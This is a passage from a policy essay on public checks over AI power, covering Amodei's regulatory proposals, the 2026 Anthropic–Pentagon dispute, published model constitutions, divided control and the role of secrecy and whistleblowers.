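The strongest reply is that Amodei has asked governments to take over much of this work. His November proposals, made after Karpf wrote, would bind Anthropic too. In the June essay published with Anthropic's legislative proposal, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If companies did nothing until Congress acted, nobody would set any limits in the meantime.

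That is a good argument for voluntary steps now, but not for letting companies decide when those steps are enough. Karpf is right that the final authority should be public. Governments can use existing laws while they write new ones, and Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies. Lawmakers should take Amodei's proposals seriously where they would cost Anthropic money, and be more careful with those that would mainly cost its rivals.

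### Which checks have people tried?

| Check | How it would work | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative consent | Elected representatives vote before the government gives AI a major new role | No general requirement in the United States |
| Courts | Judges stop unlawful uses of AI or unlawful pressure on developers | Tested in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| Public rules for models | Everyone can see which orders a model should refuse | Published by some companies, which can also change them |
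| Divided control | Several people, agencies or suppliers have to cooperate | Used in part, since the Pentagon has contracts with several AI companies |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report abuse to someone who can act | Some legal protection, with large gaps |

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but federal agencies don't generally need its consent before they give AI more authority. Requiring a vote before AI could command armed forces or run mass surveillance would force a public debate while people could still say no. Such laws work only if the legislature is willing to enforce them. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits military action without Congress's approval to about 60 days, but in 2011 President Obama continued the Libya campaign past that limit, arguing that it did not count as "hostilities".

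Courts have already heard a dispute over military AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop doing business with the company. A federal judge in California blocked those measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

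The dispute showed that a company can resist a government, at least for a while. It also showed that competition between companies is a limited check, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar restrictions, but a government that can switch suppliers can look for the one that objects least. Restrictions written into law would apply to every supplier.

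Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave. It requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Publishing such rules lets outsiders test whether a model follows them. But the constitution doesn't fully apply to some specialised models, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Governments could require every model they buy to have the same rule against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and have outside auditors confirm that no one has removed it.

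A government that buys from several companies only partly divides control. If each system can act alone, an abuser needs to get just one of them to comply. A stronger rule would require two officials from different agencies to approve the most dangerous uses, with a separate supplier's model checking the instructions. The protection depends on which decisions the rule covers. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president alone can give the order.

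Secrecy weakens all of these checks. For years, the US National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans. A secret court had approved the programme and congressional committees knew about it, but the public learned the details only in 2013, because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress voted to end it. A secret AGI project could do far more damage in two years, so Congress would have to give its overseers the power to stop an abuse immediately, before the project began.
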